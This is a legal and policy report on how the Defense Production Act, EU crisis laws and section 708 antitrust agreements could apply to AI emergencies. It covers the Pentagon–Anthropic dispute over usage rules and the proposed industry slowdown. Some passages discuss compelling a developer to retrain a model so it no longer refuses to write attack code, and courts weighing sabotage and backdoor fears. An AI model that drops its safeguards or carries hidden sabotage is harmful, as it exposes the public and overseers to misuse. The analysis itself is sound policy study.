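Such a contract could also be useful if Congress lets the DPA expire on December 11, 2026. During a lapse, agencies can't sign new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones. But they can arguably still place rated orders under standing contracts that already have a rating, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. That legal uncertainty would worry a supplier's lawyers, so agencies would do better to place urgent orders before the deadline.

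### Priority ratings during COVID-19

The pandemic is the best recent test of priority ratings outside the military. By December 2020 the government had rated 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies, according to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Many more orders probably moved up the queue, because each company had to pass its rating on to suppliers.

The ratings mostly helped companies get equipment and materials. In February 2021, for example, the Biden administration said it would use them to get filling pumps and filtration units to Pfizer sooner. Vaccine output rose steeply that spring, but manufacturers were also opening new production lines and getting better at running them, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from the ratings.

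The same problem arises with ventilators. In April 2020 the health department gave General Motors a rated contract for 30,000 of them by the end of August, and the company delivered. But GM and its partner Ventec had already started preparing before the president ordered the use of the DPA. The rating probably made more difference to their suppliers, which had to put ventilator parts ahead of other work.

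The harm to other patients is easier to trace. In December 2020 the drug company Horizon Therapeutics announced a shortage of Tepezza, a treatment for thyroid eye disease. Its manufacturing contractor, Catalent, had canceled production slots to make room for rated vaccine orders. Patients went without the drug until supplies resumed the following April.

Ratings also affected other vaccines. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, publicly asked President Biden to let more raw materials leave the United States. American officials denied that there was an export ban, but American suppliers had to fill rated orders first, which could delay foreign orders. In June the administration removed the ratings for the AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi vaccines, none of which was authorized in the United States, so that suppliers could decide which orders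 to fill first.

An AI emergency could cause the same kind of side effects much faster. A drug factory schedules production weeks or months ahead, so customers get some warning. A cloud company can take servers away from a customer in minutes, and it may not know what the customer uses them for. Agencies could reduce the risk by asking large cloud companies, before an emergency, which workloads they must never interrupt.

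### More orders than supply

Priority ratings work best when the government needs a small share of the existing supply. If defenders need more computing than a developer has, filling their orders first will still leave them short.

A rating can still increase the output of a particular product. Suppose a new data center has 10,000 idle servers because it lacks a few cooling pumps. A DX order for the pumps would allow all the servers to run and would delay only the buyer who was next in line for pumps. The vaccine makers' filters and filling pumps were bottlenecks of this kind. Officials can find such bottlenecks only if they know what each facility is waiting for, so they would need good information about supply chains before the crisis.

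Priority orders offer fewer quick gains for electricity. The DPA allows priority ratings for projects that maximize domestic energy supplies, according to *Industrial Priorities for Energy Programs* (2026) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. A rating could therefore get a transformer or gas turbine to a new power plant sooner. But it would delay equipment for another plant, and neither plant would be finished in the week of the emergency.

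Ratings also lose their value when too many buyers have them. Early in the Second World War, American agencies gave so many orders high ratings that a high rating no longer guaranteed anything. Officials added still higher grades, but those lost their value too. In late 1942 the War Production Board announced the Controlled Materials Plan, which gave each claimant agency a fixed amount of steel, copper and aluminum.

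The modern equivalent is an allocation order, which can require a company to reserve capacity for rated orders it hasn't yet received, or limit how much of a scarce resource may go to a particular use. The order must give exact start and end dates and explain how it affects DX, DO and unrated orders, according to the eCFR. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to keep scarce masks and gloves from leaving the country.

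An allocation order would suit a large AI emergency better than multiple DX orders. If the Pentagon, hospitals and power companies all needed the same cluster and had only ratings to rely on, each one's access would depend largely on which agency had used the higher symbol and whose delivery date came first. An official making an allocation can consider all the needs together, but deciding each user's share would take time unless officials had worked out a rough division beforehand.

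### Security-of-supply arrangements with allies

An American priority rating has no force outside the United States. Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. A rated order would bind Nvidia and TSMC's plants in Arizona, but not TSMC's plants in Taiwan. Nvidia could give the government chips it had in stock or put the government first in line for the next shipment, but it couldn't legally force the Taiwanese plants to produce that shipment sooner.

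For military supplies, the Pentagon tries to fill this gap with security-of-supply arrangements, in which the United States and a partner country each promise to help the other get priority from its own companies. The arrangements are generally non-binding, and in several countries companies sign up voluntarily to a code of conduct. Canada is more closely tied to the American system, and a company that needs Canadian goods for a rated order can apply for help through the Commerce Department.

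In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added nine countries to its published list of partners: Denmark, Estonia, Israel, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, Norway, Singapore and South Korea. Taiwan was not on the list. India signed an arrangement in August 2024. Of the new partners, South Korea matters most for AI because its companies make much of the world's advanced memory. The Netherlands, an earlier partner, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips.

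These arrangements help less in a civilian emergency, because they are agreements with the Pentagon and cover defense needs. Asking South Korea for memory chips to protect American hospitals would stretch their usual purpose, though a friendly government might well agree. An ally under attack could also ask the United States to prioritize an order for its own critical infrastructure, and the request would need a determination through FEMA. If both countries were under attack, officials in Washington would have to choose between American and foreign customers.

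### Priority orders in the European Union

The European Union has two laws that provide for priority orders, and both depend on a crisis procedure that the American system doesn't have. The Chips Act, in force since September 2023, covers semiconductors. The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026, covers many other goods but excludes semiconductors.

Under the Chips Act, the European Commission must first find a serious chip shortage that threatens important sectors such as health or energy. It then proposes a "crisis stage", which the member states' governments must approve in the Council. The Commission can issue a priority-rated order to a chip factory, at a fair and reasonable price, only after that approval. The order overrides the factory's other contracts, and the factory isn't liable to its other customers for the resulting delays.

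The Commission can send these orders only to factories that applied for a special status under the act and to companies that agreed to accept such orders when they took public money. Both can ask to be excused if they lack the capacity or if the order would impose an unreasonable economic burden. A company that disobeys without an excuse faces a penalty of up to 1.5% of its average daily turnover for each working day. For a company with an annual turnover of €3.65 billion, the maximum is €150,000 a day, compared with a maximum fine of $10,000 in the United States.

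The Chips Act would do little for AI directly, because the leading AI processors come from factories outside Europe. It is better suited to shortages of the chips used in cars and industrial equipment. Europe had such a shortage in late 2025, after a dispute over control of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia disrupted its exports from China. The EU responded with monitoring and diplomacy, without activating the Act's crisis stage. Priority orders to European factories would have been of limited use, since Nexperia packaged most of its chips in China.

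The newer emergency act has a vigilance mode, in which officials monitor supplies of important goods, and an emergency mode. The Council activates each mode for up to six months at a time and can extend it. In emergency mode, the Commission can send a company a priority-rated request for crisis-relevant goods. The company can decline, but if it accepts, the request takes precedence over its other contracts, and the company can be fined for deliberately failing to honor it.

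Neither law would help European officials much if they needed computing power within days. One covers chip manufacturing, and the other allows priority requests only for goods, while server rental is a service. Asking a cloud company for capacity under an ordinary contract would probably be faster than waiting for the Council. An American agency could place a rated order for servers the same day and demand an answer within hours, provided that the servers were in the United States and Congress had kept the law authorizing such orders in force.

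## Forcing a company to supply on the government's terms

A company that gets a rated order for something it already sells mainly loses control over its schedule. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted more than that from Anthropic. It threatened to use the Defense Production Act so that it could use the company's model, Claude, without two limits in the contract. The law treats three kinds of demand differently: faster service, use without contract limits, and building something new. The table applies each to an attack on hospitals.

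| Demand | Example | American legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Serve us first | Scan hospital software before running a bank's job | Priority power in DPA Title I, well established |
| Accept a contract you refused | Sell model access to Homeland Security after declining to | Acceptance clause in Title I, rarely tested on an unwilling firm |
| Supply without your usage rules | Give hospitals access without checking each user | Acceptance or allocation under Title I, contested |
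| Build or retrain a different product | Train a version that no longer refuses to write attack code | The same clauses, with a weaker argument |
| Hand over the property | Give officials the servers or a copy of the weights | Requisition, with no general power since 1953 |

### The 2023 reporting requirement

Before 2026, the government had used the act on AI developers mainly to get information. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on Title VII to make companies report on their training runs, protection of model weights and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, probably more than any model released by then had used. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finalized it, and President Trump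 revoked the order on his first day back in office.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argues that this precedent helps both the government and developers. A developer can no longer easily claim that the act doesn't cover AI at all, but a duty to file reports is far milder than a duty to supply a product. In an emergency, officials could use the reporting power to find out which developers have spare computing capacity before issuing any orders.

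### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage rules for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the rules and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model, so it relied on the Pentagon to follow them.

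In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment, and the Pentagon asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance AI makes possible. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

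Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might use the DPA to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile because they implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and that its product was essential. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

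The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. Hegseth also declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have cut the company off from Amazon and Google, whose data centers it needs to run Claude. Yet he gave the military six months to switch to other models. *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat by that day. A day later OpenAI announced its own contract for classified work and said the contract had similar limits, although commentators disagree about whether those limits go beyond existing law.

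### Two courts and two statutes

A supply chain risk designation lets an agency exclude a vendor from its purchases and from the work its contractors do for it. It doesn't compel the vendor to supply anything. Two statutes authorize such designations, and the Pentagon used both against Anthropic. On March 9, Anthropic challenged one designation in a federal court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

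Anthropic won in California. The judge temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled on August 27 that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its criticism. She found no sound basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and noted that the company has no backdoor into Claude once the Pentagon installs it. She also counted the DPA threat against the government, because officials who really feared sabotage would hardly have proposed compelling the use of Claude.

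The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* on September 25, 2026, holding that the department had ample support for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, and these had stopped it from doing some tasks government users requested. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation already under way.

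The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the statutes differ. The statute in the California case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", a term that fits poorly with an American company in a contract dispute. The statute in the Washington case covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. The judges also focused on different versions of Claude. The lack of a backdoor is reassuring about the model the Pentagon already has, but not about the newer ones the military will want. Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, said at the May hearing that AI would be totally different in three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

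The two courts do disagree on free speech. The California judge thought the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit thought the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing an essential contract term.

For now the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). It can't stop contractors from using Claude elsewhere, and the Justice Department conceded in the California case that the designation doesn't let it do so (Wiley, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case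 Next?* that it would agree. Neither ruling settles what the DPA allows, because the Pentagon never issued an order under it.

### Making a company accept a contract

Title I lets the president "require acceptance and performance" of defense contracts by anyone he finds capable of performing them. Suppose a developer sells model access to thousands of companies but refuses to sell it to Homeland Security. The department would argue that protecting hospitals counts as national defense and that the developer can obviously do the work, so it has to accept the contract.

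The developer's best answer is that the act grants this power only "for the purpose of assuring such priority". On that reading, officials can move an order ahead of others but can't force a company to accept a customer it doesn't want. The government would reply that priority is worthless if a company can avoid it by refusing the contract. The Commerce Department's rules support the government, since they require suppliers to accept rated orders unless a listed ground for refusal applies.

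The government's side of this argument is much stronger. But most companies want the Pentagon's business, so courts have rarely had to decide what happens when one doesn't.

### Removing the usage rules

The government's case for getting Claude without Anthropic's rules would go roughly like this:

1. Access to an AI model is a service that the DPA covers.
2. Claude without the rules is the same service, because the weights and abilities don't change.
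3. The DPA lets the government override a supplier's terms of sale.
4. So the government can require Anthropic to supply Claude without the rules.

The first premise is fairly safe, and the two sides mainly disagree about the second. Anthropic would say that its rules are part of what it sells and that it offers Claude to nobody without them. It could then rely on the provision that lets suppliers refuse orders for things they don't supply. The government could respond that the rules are only written terms, and that Anthropic had already relaxed many of them for the Pentagon without building a new product each time.

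It is hard to tell whether a company that drops a restriction is still supplying the same product or service. A car rental company that forbids racing supplies the same car whether or not the customer races it. But a security firm that bars its guards from firing first would arguably be selling a different service if it dropped that rule. An AI model that only answers questions is more like the car, while one that chooses targets by itself is more like the guard.

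The government has two ways to establish the third premise. The Commerce Department can set aside a supplier's usual right to insist on its regular terms. Officials could also use the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks necessary for national defense.

Anthropic would object that allocating something means dividing it among users, and that deleting a contract clause doesn't do this. Hegseth had also told the company that he had many other vendors, which makes it awkward to argue that Claude was scarce. The government's best reply relies on the word "conditions" and the discretion the act gives the president. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of this language arguably favors the government, but he agrees with the legal researcher Charlie Bullock that neither side has "a slam dunk".

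In the hospital example, the rule blocking supply would probably be the security check on each user. Even if officials could legally override the check, an attacker could pose as a hospital, so they would do better to help the developer check users faster.

### Ordering a different product

Removing a contract clause does not remove restrictions that a developer has trained into its model. Officials would have to make the company retrain the model to do that. The act's definition of "services" includes the development of critical technology, so the government could argue that retraining counts as a service.

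The government has a much weaker argument for making a company retrain a model, because a retrained model looks like a new product, and companies may refuse orders for items they don't supply. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest court, argues that if Congress had meant to make companies produce things they don't ordinarily supply, the law should say so clearly. Courts might agree under the major questions doctrine, which makes them skeptical of sweeping powers based on vague wording. The government would reply that the refusal rule is a default that Commerce can set aside, and that FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have read the act more broadly.

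During the pandemic, General Motors started work on ventilators before it got its rated contract, so no court had to decide whether the government could have forced a carmaker to make them.

The closest comparison is the FBI's attempt to make Apple help unlock iPhones. In February 2016, a magistrate judge in California ordered the company to write software that would let investigators make unlimited guesses at the passcode of a dead terrorist's phone. Apple objected that the FBI was making it build a tool that undermined its own product. The FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court ruled on the order. In a separate case in New York, a magistrate judge refused a similar request, concluding that Congress had chosen not to give the government the power it wanted.

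Those cases arose under the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders to support powers they already have. The DPA was written to compel companies, so the government would start from a stronger position than the FBI did. But the New York judge's reasoning could still apply if the DPA's power covers only products a company already supplies.

A developer could also argue that forced retraining violates the First Amendment because deciding what a model will and won't do is an editorial choice, which the Constitution protects. On this view, the government can't make a company build a model that expresses values the company rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some choices by social media companies about what to show users are protected expression, but several justices doubted how far this protection extends.

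The government's best reply is that it's buying a tool. The output of a targeting system in a military network isn't meant for the public, and nobody would mistake it for Anthropic's opinion. This reply seems strong for a model that only the military uses, but weaker if the government demanded changes to the version that everyone uses.

Time may matter more than any of these arguments. Because willful refusal is a crime, a company that gets a DPA order would probably comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order, which a court can sometimes do within days. If the court declined, the government could have priority access, and perhaps looser terms, for most of a short crisis. A retrained model, however, might not be ready before the crisis ended, because the company would have to train and test it, and its engineers could resign rather than do the work.

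### Requisition

Requisition takes property out of its owner's control, whereas allocation leaves servers in the owner's hands and directs what they are used for.

Title II of the original DPA let the president requisition equipment, materials and facilities needed for national defense. He had to find that the need was immediate, that no other source of supply would do, and that he had exhausted all other means of getting the property on fair terms. President Truman didn't use this title when he seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike. His lawyers told the Supreme Court that the title's procedure for taking real estate was too cumbersome for the crisis, and the Court ruled the seizure unlawful. Congress let the title lapse in 1953 and has never restored it.

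Some narrower powers remain. The Military Selective Service Act, for example, lets the president take over a plant, mine or other facility that refuses certain orders for the armed forces. But the act covers articles and materials, so it's a poor fit for cloud computing, and it wouldn't help hospitals.

Other countries have kept broader powers. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act allows requisition without compensation. China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 requires companies to hand over civilian resources that the state requisitions after ordering a mobilization.

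A general requisition power would be less useful for AI than it was for trucks, which soldiers could drive away. Officials who took over a data center would still need the people who run it. A model's weights are easy to copy, and the developer would keep the original, but fair compensation would be very hard to work out because the developer might lose almost nothing, or might lose much of its value if the government's copy leaked. Requisition makes most sense for hardware that nobody is willing to operate, such as the servers of a bankrupt data-center company.

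### What compulsion does to preparedness

A government that can credibly threaten to compel a company may never need to do it, because, as Baker notes, merely having a power can give it enough leverage to get results through consultation. But Hegseth's threat against Anthropic failed within two days. Other leading developers had reportedly already agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work when he made it, so it can't have persuaded them either.

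The dispute also made the government less prepared for an emergency, since federal agencies then needed White House permission to use Mythos.

Other companies may conclude that selling to the Pentagon is too risky. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) reports that several administrations have tried to coax technology companies into military work, with mixed results. TechNet (2026), a technology trade group, and other industry associations backed Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argued in its rehearing request that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. There is little sign so far of companies leaving, and OpenAI signed its contract the day after the designation.

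The DPA still applies to a company that avoids government work, because Title I covers any firm that can do the job. But such a company would be much less useful when an order arrived. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get the clearance it needed to support classified projects, and a priority order could not have shortened that to a week.

Rozenshtein would rather have Congress decide how the military may use AI, which would leave the Pentagon and its suppliers much less to dispute. Without such a law, they could still settle much of this in a contract that lists which usage rules officials may suspend in an emergency, who must approve the suspension and how long it lasts. Some of the disagreement is also about facts, such as whether a model reliably tells soldiers from civilians. The Pentagon and a developer can test this together in peacetime so that they have evidence to rely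 on in a crisis.

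## Agreements that let competitors cooperate in a crisis

Some emergencies need several developers to act together, and a contract between the government and one developer isn't enough for that. Suppose attackers are using AI to break into American hospitals, and three rival developers have models that can find the security flaws before the attackers do. To avoid scanning the same software three times, the developers agree that one will serve eastern hospitals, another western hospitals, and the third water utilities. The plan is sensible, but it is ordinarily a crime for competitors to divide customers among themselves.

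Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn the most harmful kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or divide up customers, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Companies that lose a private lawsuit pay three times the damage they caused, and executives can go to prison for up to ten years.

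The antitrust risk depends on what the companies share or agree to do. Sharing warnings about cyberattacks is fairly safe, as the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, said in 2014. Sharing information about spare computing capacity is riskier, because a company that knows how much its rivals have left can guess what they will charge. Agreeing on release dates is riskier still, because customers benefit when developers race to release better models.

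Concern for safety doesn't excuse an agreement that suppresses competition. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers told the Supreme Court that it banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering could endanger the public. The Court ruled against the society and said that antitrust defendants cannot argue that competition itself is unreasonable.

### How a voluntary agreement works

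Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets rivals cooperate under government supervision and gives them a defense if someone sues. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Title 50*, officials set up an agreement in five steps:

1. The president finds that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense" or to preparedness programs. He can then delegate the rest to a Senate-confirmed official, the agreement's sponsor.
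2. The sponsor consults the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before talking to companies, and gets the Attorney General's approval for the talks.
3. The sponsor announces a drafting meeting at least seven days ahead and chairs it. The Attorney General and the FTC's chair attend or send someone. The public can attend too, unless the sponsor finds that the subject justifies a closed meeting, and someone must keep a full transcript.
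4. The sponsor certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress.
5. The Attorney General consults the FTC's chair and then publishes a finding that nothing less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose.

The agreement can be general, because the companies also write a plan of action that details how they will carry it out. Each plan needs its own certification and finding.

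If officials run the two fixed waits one after the other, they need 17 days just to reach the first drafting meeting. In 2009, Congress created a shortcut for events that have degraded or destroyed critical infrastructure. If the president personally determines that an agreement is necessary, the sponsor can skip the ten-day consultation and publish notice of the meeting as soon as practicable. A credible warning of an imminent attack on hospitals probably wouldn't qualify, because no infrastructure would have been damaged yet.

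Once an agreement is running, a federal employee must attend every meeting, and the companies must keep records that the sponsor, the Attorney General and the FTC can inspect. The participants must be reasonably representative of their industry, so the three biggest developers couldn't leave out everyone else. The agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it. The sponsor or the Attorney General can end it at any time, and the companies have no protection for anything they do afterwards.

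The antitrust defense covers civil and criminal cases under federal law and similar state laws. It also covers the drafting talks if the president initiated the agreement. But a company has to prove that it followed the rules, that its conduct fell within the agreement, and that officials authorized and actively supervised the agreement. The company loses the defense if its opponent shows that it acted in order to violate antitrust law. A company that met all the requirements could therefore still spend years in court proving that it did.

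Section 708 also gives companies some protection from customers' lawsuits. A company that breaks a contract mainly because of action it took under the agreement during an emergency has a defense, although it must still limit the customer's losses as far as possible. A cloud company that paused a bank's job to lend servers to a rival could use this defense even if it had received no rated order.

Section 708 has no expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so it would remain in force if Congress let most of the DPA lapse on December 11. But it might be less useful on its own, because the act's broad definition of "national defense" is in a section that does expire. During a lapse, a company's lawyers could reasonably ask whether protecting a civilian hospital still counts as national defense. Officials would be wise to finish any AI agreement while the definition is in force.

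### Ships, masks and missiles

The longest-running agreements cover shipping. Under the Transportation Department's two sealift programs, shipping companies promise vessels to the military for a war or other crisis. Operators of cargo ships commit capacity in stages and get priority for the Pentagon's peacetime cargo in return. This priority gives them a commercial reason to stay in the program for years, which a purely defensive AI agreement would not offer.

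The 2020 pandemic agreement shows how slow the process can be when officials start it during an emergency. President Trump delegated the power for COVID-19 on March 27. FEMA (2020) published a notice on May 12 calling a drafting meeting for May 21. It published the finished agreement on August 17, 143 days after the delegation. Even then, the agency had not invited any organizations to join, according to *FEMA pitches voluntary DPA pact to bolster medical supply chain during pandemic*.

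The agreement created a committee, chaired by FEMA, in which companies and officials could plan the supply of medical goods. In December FEMA (2020) announced a plan of action for making and distributing masks and other protective equipment. FEMA's *Pandemic Response Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2021) added four more plans in May 2021, including one for test kits. Another plan, on healthcare supply chains, followed in February 2022, and FEMA (2022) was still scheduling meetings that April. These plans may have improved coordination in later waves, but they came too late to ease the shortages of spring 2020.

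A faster option for companies was to ask the antitrust agencies to review their plans. In March 2020 the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer urgent COVID-19 requests within seven days of getting the information they needed. On April 4 the department told five medical distributors, including McKesson and Cardinal Health, that it didn't intend to challenge their joint work with the government to speed up supplies. This kind of statement, called a business review letter, tells a company how the department currently sees its plans, but it doesn't stop customers from suing.

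Britain also moved much faster. On March 19, 2020, ministers announced that supermarkets could share stock data, warehouses and delivery vans, and before the end of the month they issued an order excluding this cooperation from competition law. The order didn't let the supermarkets share information about prices. British law already allowed ministers to make such exclusions for exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy, so they didn't have to draft an agreement with the companies first.

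The latest American use of section 708 concerns weapons. On June 11, 2026, President Trump made the finding that the section requires and delegated authority to Hegseth. Trump cited limited production capacity and fragile supply chains, according to *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Solid rocket motors were among the scarcest parts. An agreement could let missile makers decide together whose program gets the next batch of motors, which would be very risky under ordinary antitrust law. But Bloomberg Government's *Trump Taps Defense Act to Boost Stockpiles Worn by Iran War* (2026) reported that Trump's memo didn't explain how the agreements would go beyond the administration's existing work with contractors.

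### What an AI agreement could cover

The table sets out what AI developers might want to agree on. The ratings are judgments, since no AI agreement exists under section 708.

| What the companies would do | Antitrust risk without an agreement | Fit with section 708 |
|---|---|---|
| Pool computing and divide up the defenders | High | Good |
| Warn each other about a dangerous capability | Low, if they leave out prices and launch plans | Good, but often unnecessary |
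| Coordinate patches for software flaws | Low | Good, but often unnecessary |
| Delay a release for a fixed period | High | Possible for a specific threat |
| Slow down AI development in general | Very high | Poor |

**Pooling computing** most resembles the sealift programs. Several competitors would need an agreement to decide together which customers to interrupt and who will serve which hospitals. Officials would have to approve that division and keep checking it, because the companies lose their antitrust defense without active supervision. Two companies don't need such an agreement for a simple rental, like Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, which develops rival models.

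Companies already share warnings about dangerous capabilities often enough that they don't depend on section 708. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A government agreement could still reassure cautious lawyers, and it would include officials in the discussions. Its paperwork needn't delay an urgent warning much. If the subject justifies a closed meeting, the sponsor can publish the notice up to ten days afterwards, although the Attorney General, the FTC and Congress must be told beforehand.

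Security researchers routinely keep a flaw secret until the software's maker has patched it, without being regarded as a cartel. Developers would need more antitrust protection if they agreed that each would scan certain products for flaws and leave the rest to its rivals.

**Delaying a release** is the hardest item to judge. Until 2009, section 708 covered agreements for preparedness programs and for expanding supply, and a delay plainly doesn't expand supply. Congress then replaced this wording with "to help provide for the national defense". If several developers were about to release models that could exploit the same flaw in hospital software, the government could argue that a two-week delay would protect critical infrastructure while hospitals installed the fix.

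The Attorney General would then have to find that nothing less restrictive would work. Perhaps the developers could release their models only to vetted customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos, or each could decide to wait without consulting the others. A company that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, which is the main argument for a joint delay. But a joint delay wouldn't bind developers that hadn't joined, including foreign ones. FEMA's *Voluntary Agreement, Manufacture and Distribution of Critical Healthcare Resources* (2020) also outlines a pandemic agreement that participants could withdraw from. If an AI agreement allowed the same, a developer under commercial pressure could leave.

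**A general slowdown** is poorly suited to this kind of agreement because it has no obvious end date and nobody agrees on how to measure the pace of AI progress. Supervisors would struggle to tell whether a company had broken the agreement or whether the slowdown was still necessary.

### The dispute over slowing AI development

In September 2026 the AI industry's leaders proposed something close to a general slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, reported that he hoped the leading developers could agree on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".

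Amodei recognized the antitrust problem. He wrote that the government didn't need to join the talks but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A waiver for conversations wouldn't obviously cover a binding limit on how fast each company improves its products, which is the part that most needs protection.

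Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed about slowing down but said his company didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin the safety work. He is right about much of that work, since a company can admit outside evaluators, test its models more thoroughly or postpone its own release without any agreement with a rival. His argument is weaker for limits that companies would accept only if their competitors did too.

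On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow improvements to competing products, making subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages and an injunction on behalf of subscribers nationwide.

According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. It doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk.

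The companies can reply that publicly agreeing with an essay isn't the same as making a deal. Courts generally want evidence of an agreement, because rivals often reach the same conclusion independently. The plaintiffs' better evidence may be a statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Much depends on whether that work concerned safety methods or the pace of development. The subscribers would also have to show that they got worse products as a result, which is hard to measure when models are improving quickly anyway.

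Section 708 wouldn't help the companies in this case, because the president never initiated an agreement, and he seems unlikely to initiate one for a slowdown. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Trump rejected the calls for regulation and that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and antitrust exemptions. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, and that the administration called the effort "moat-digging".

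Europe gives cooperating competitors even less protection than the United States does, and an American waiver wouldn't protect a developer from the European Commission. The Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and its one soft safe harbor for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. The Commission can still reassure companies informally. In April 2020 it told an association of generic drug makers by letter that their plan to coordinate supplies of scarce hospital medicines raised no concerns.

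### Exemptions and cartels

Companies have used joint technical work to hide collusion before. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint program on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. A joint AI slowdown would be uncomfortably similar, because the carmakers in both cases were accused of holding back a technology.

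Leading AI companies would also have a reason to want a slowdown, because it could save them billions of dollars on computing and make it harder for smaller rivals to catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules while protected by a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

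Supporters of cooperation can answer that competition sometimes causes the danger. If a developer holds back a model to fix a serious flaw, its customers may move to a rival that released its model without fixing a similar flaw. Much of the harm from a bad release falls on people who never bought the product, such as patients in a hospital that attackers shut down. Antitrust law protects customers from slow progress, but it does little for these patients. The lawsuit also shows that companies have reason to fear talking to each other.

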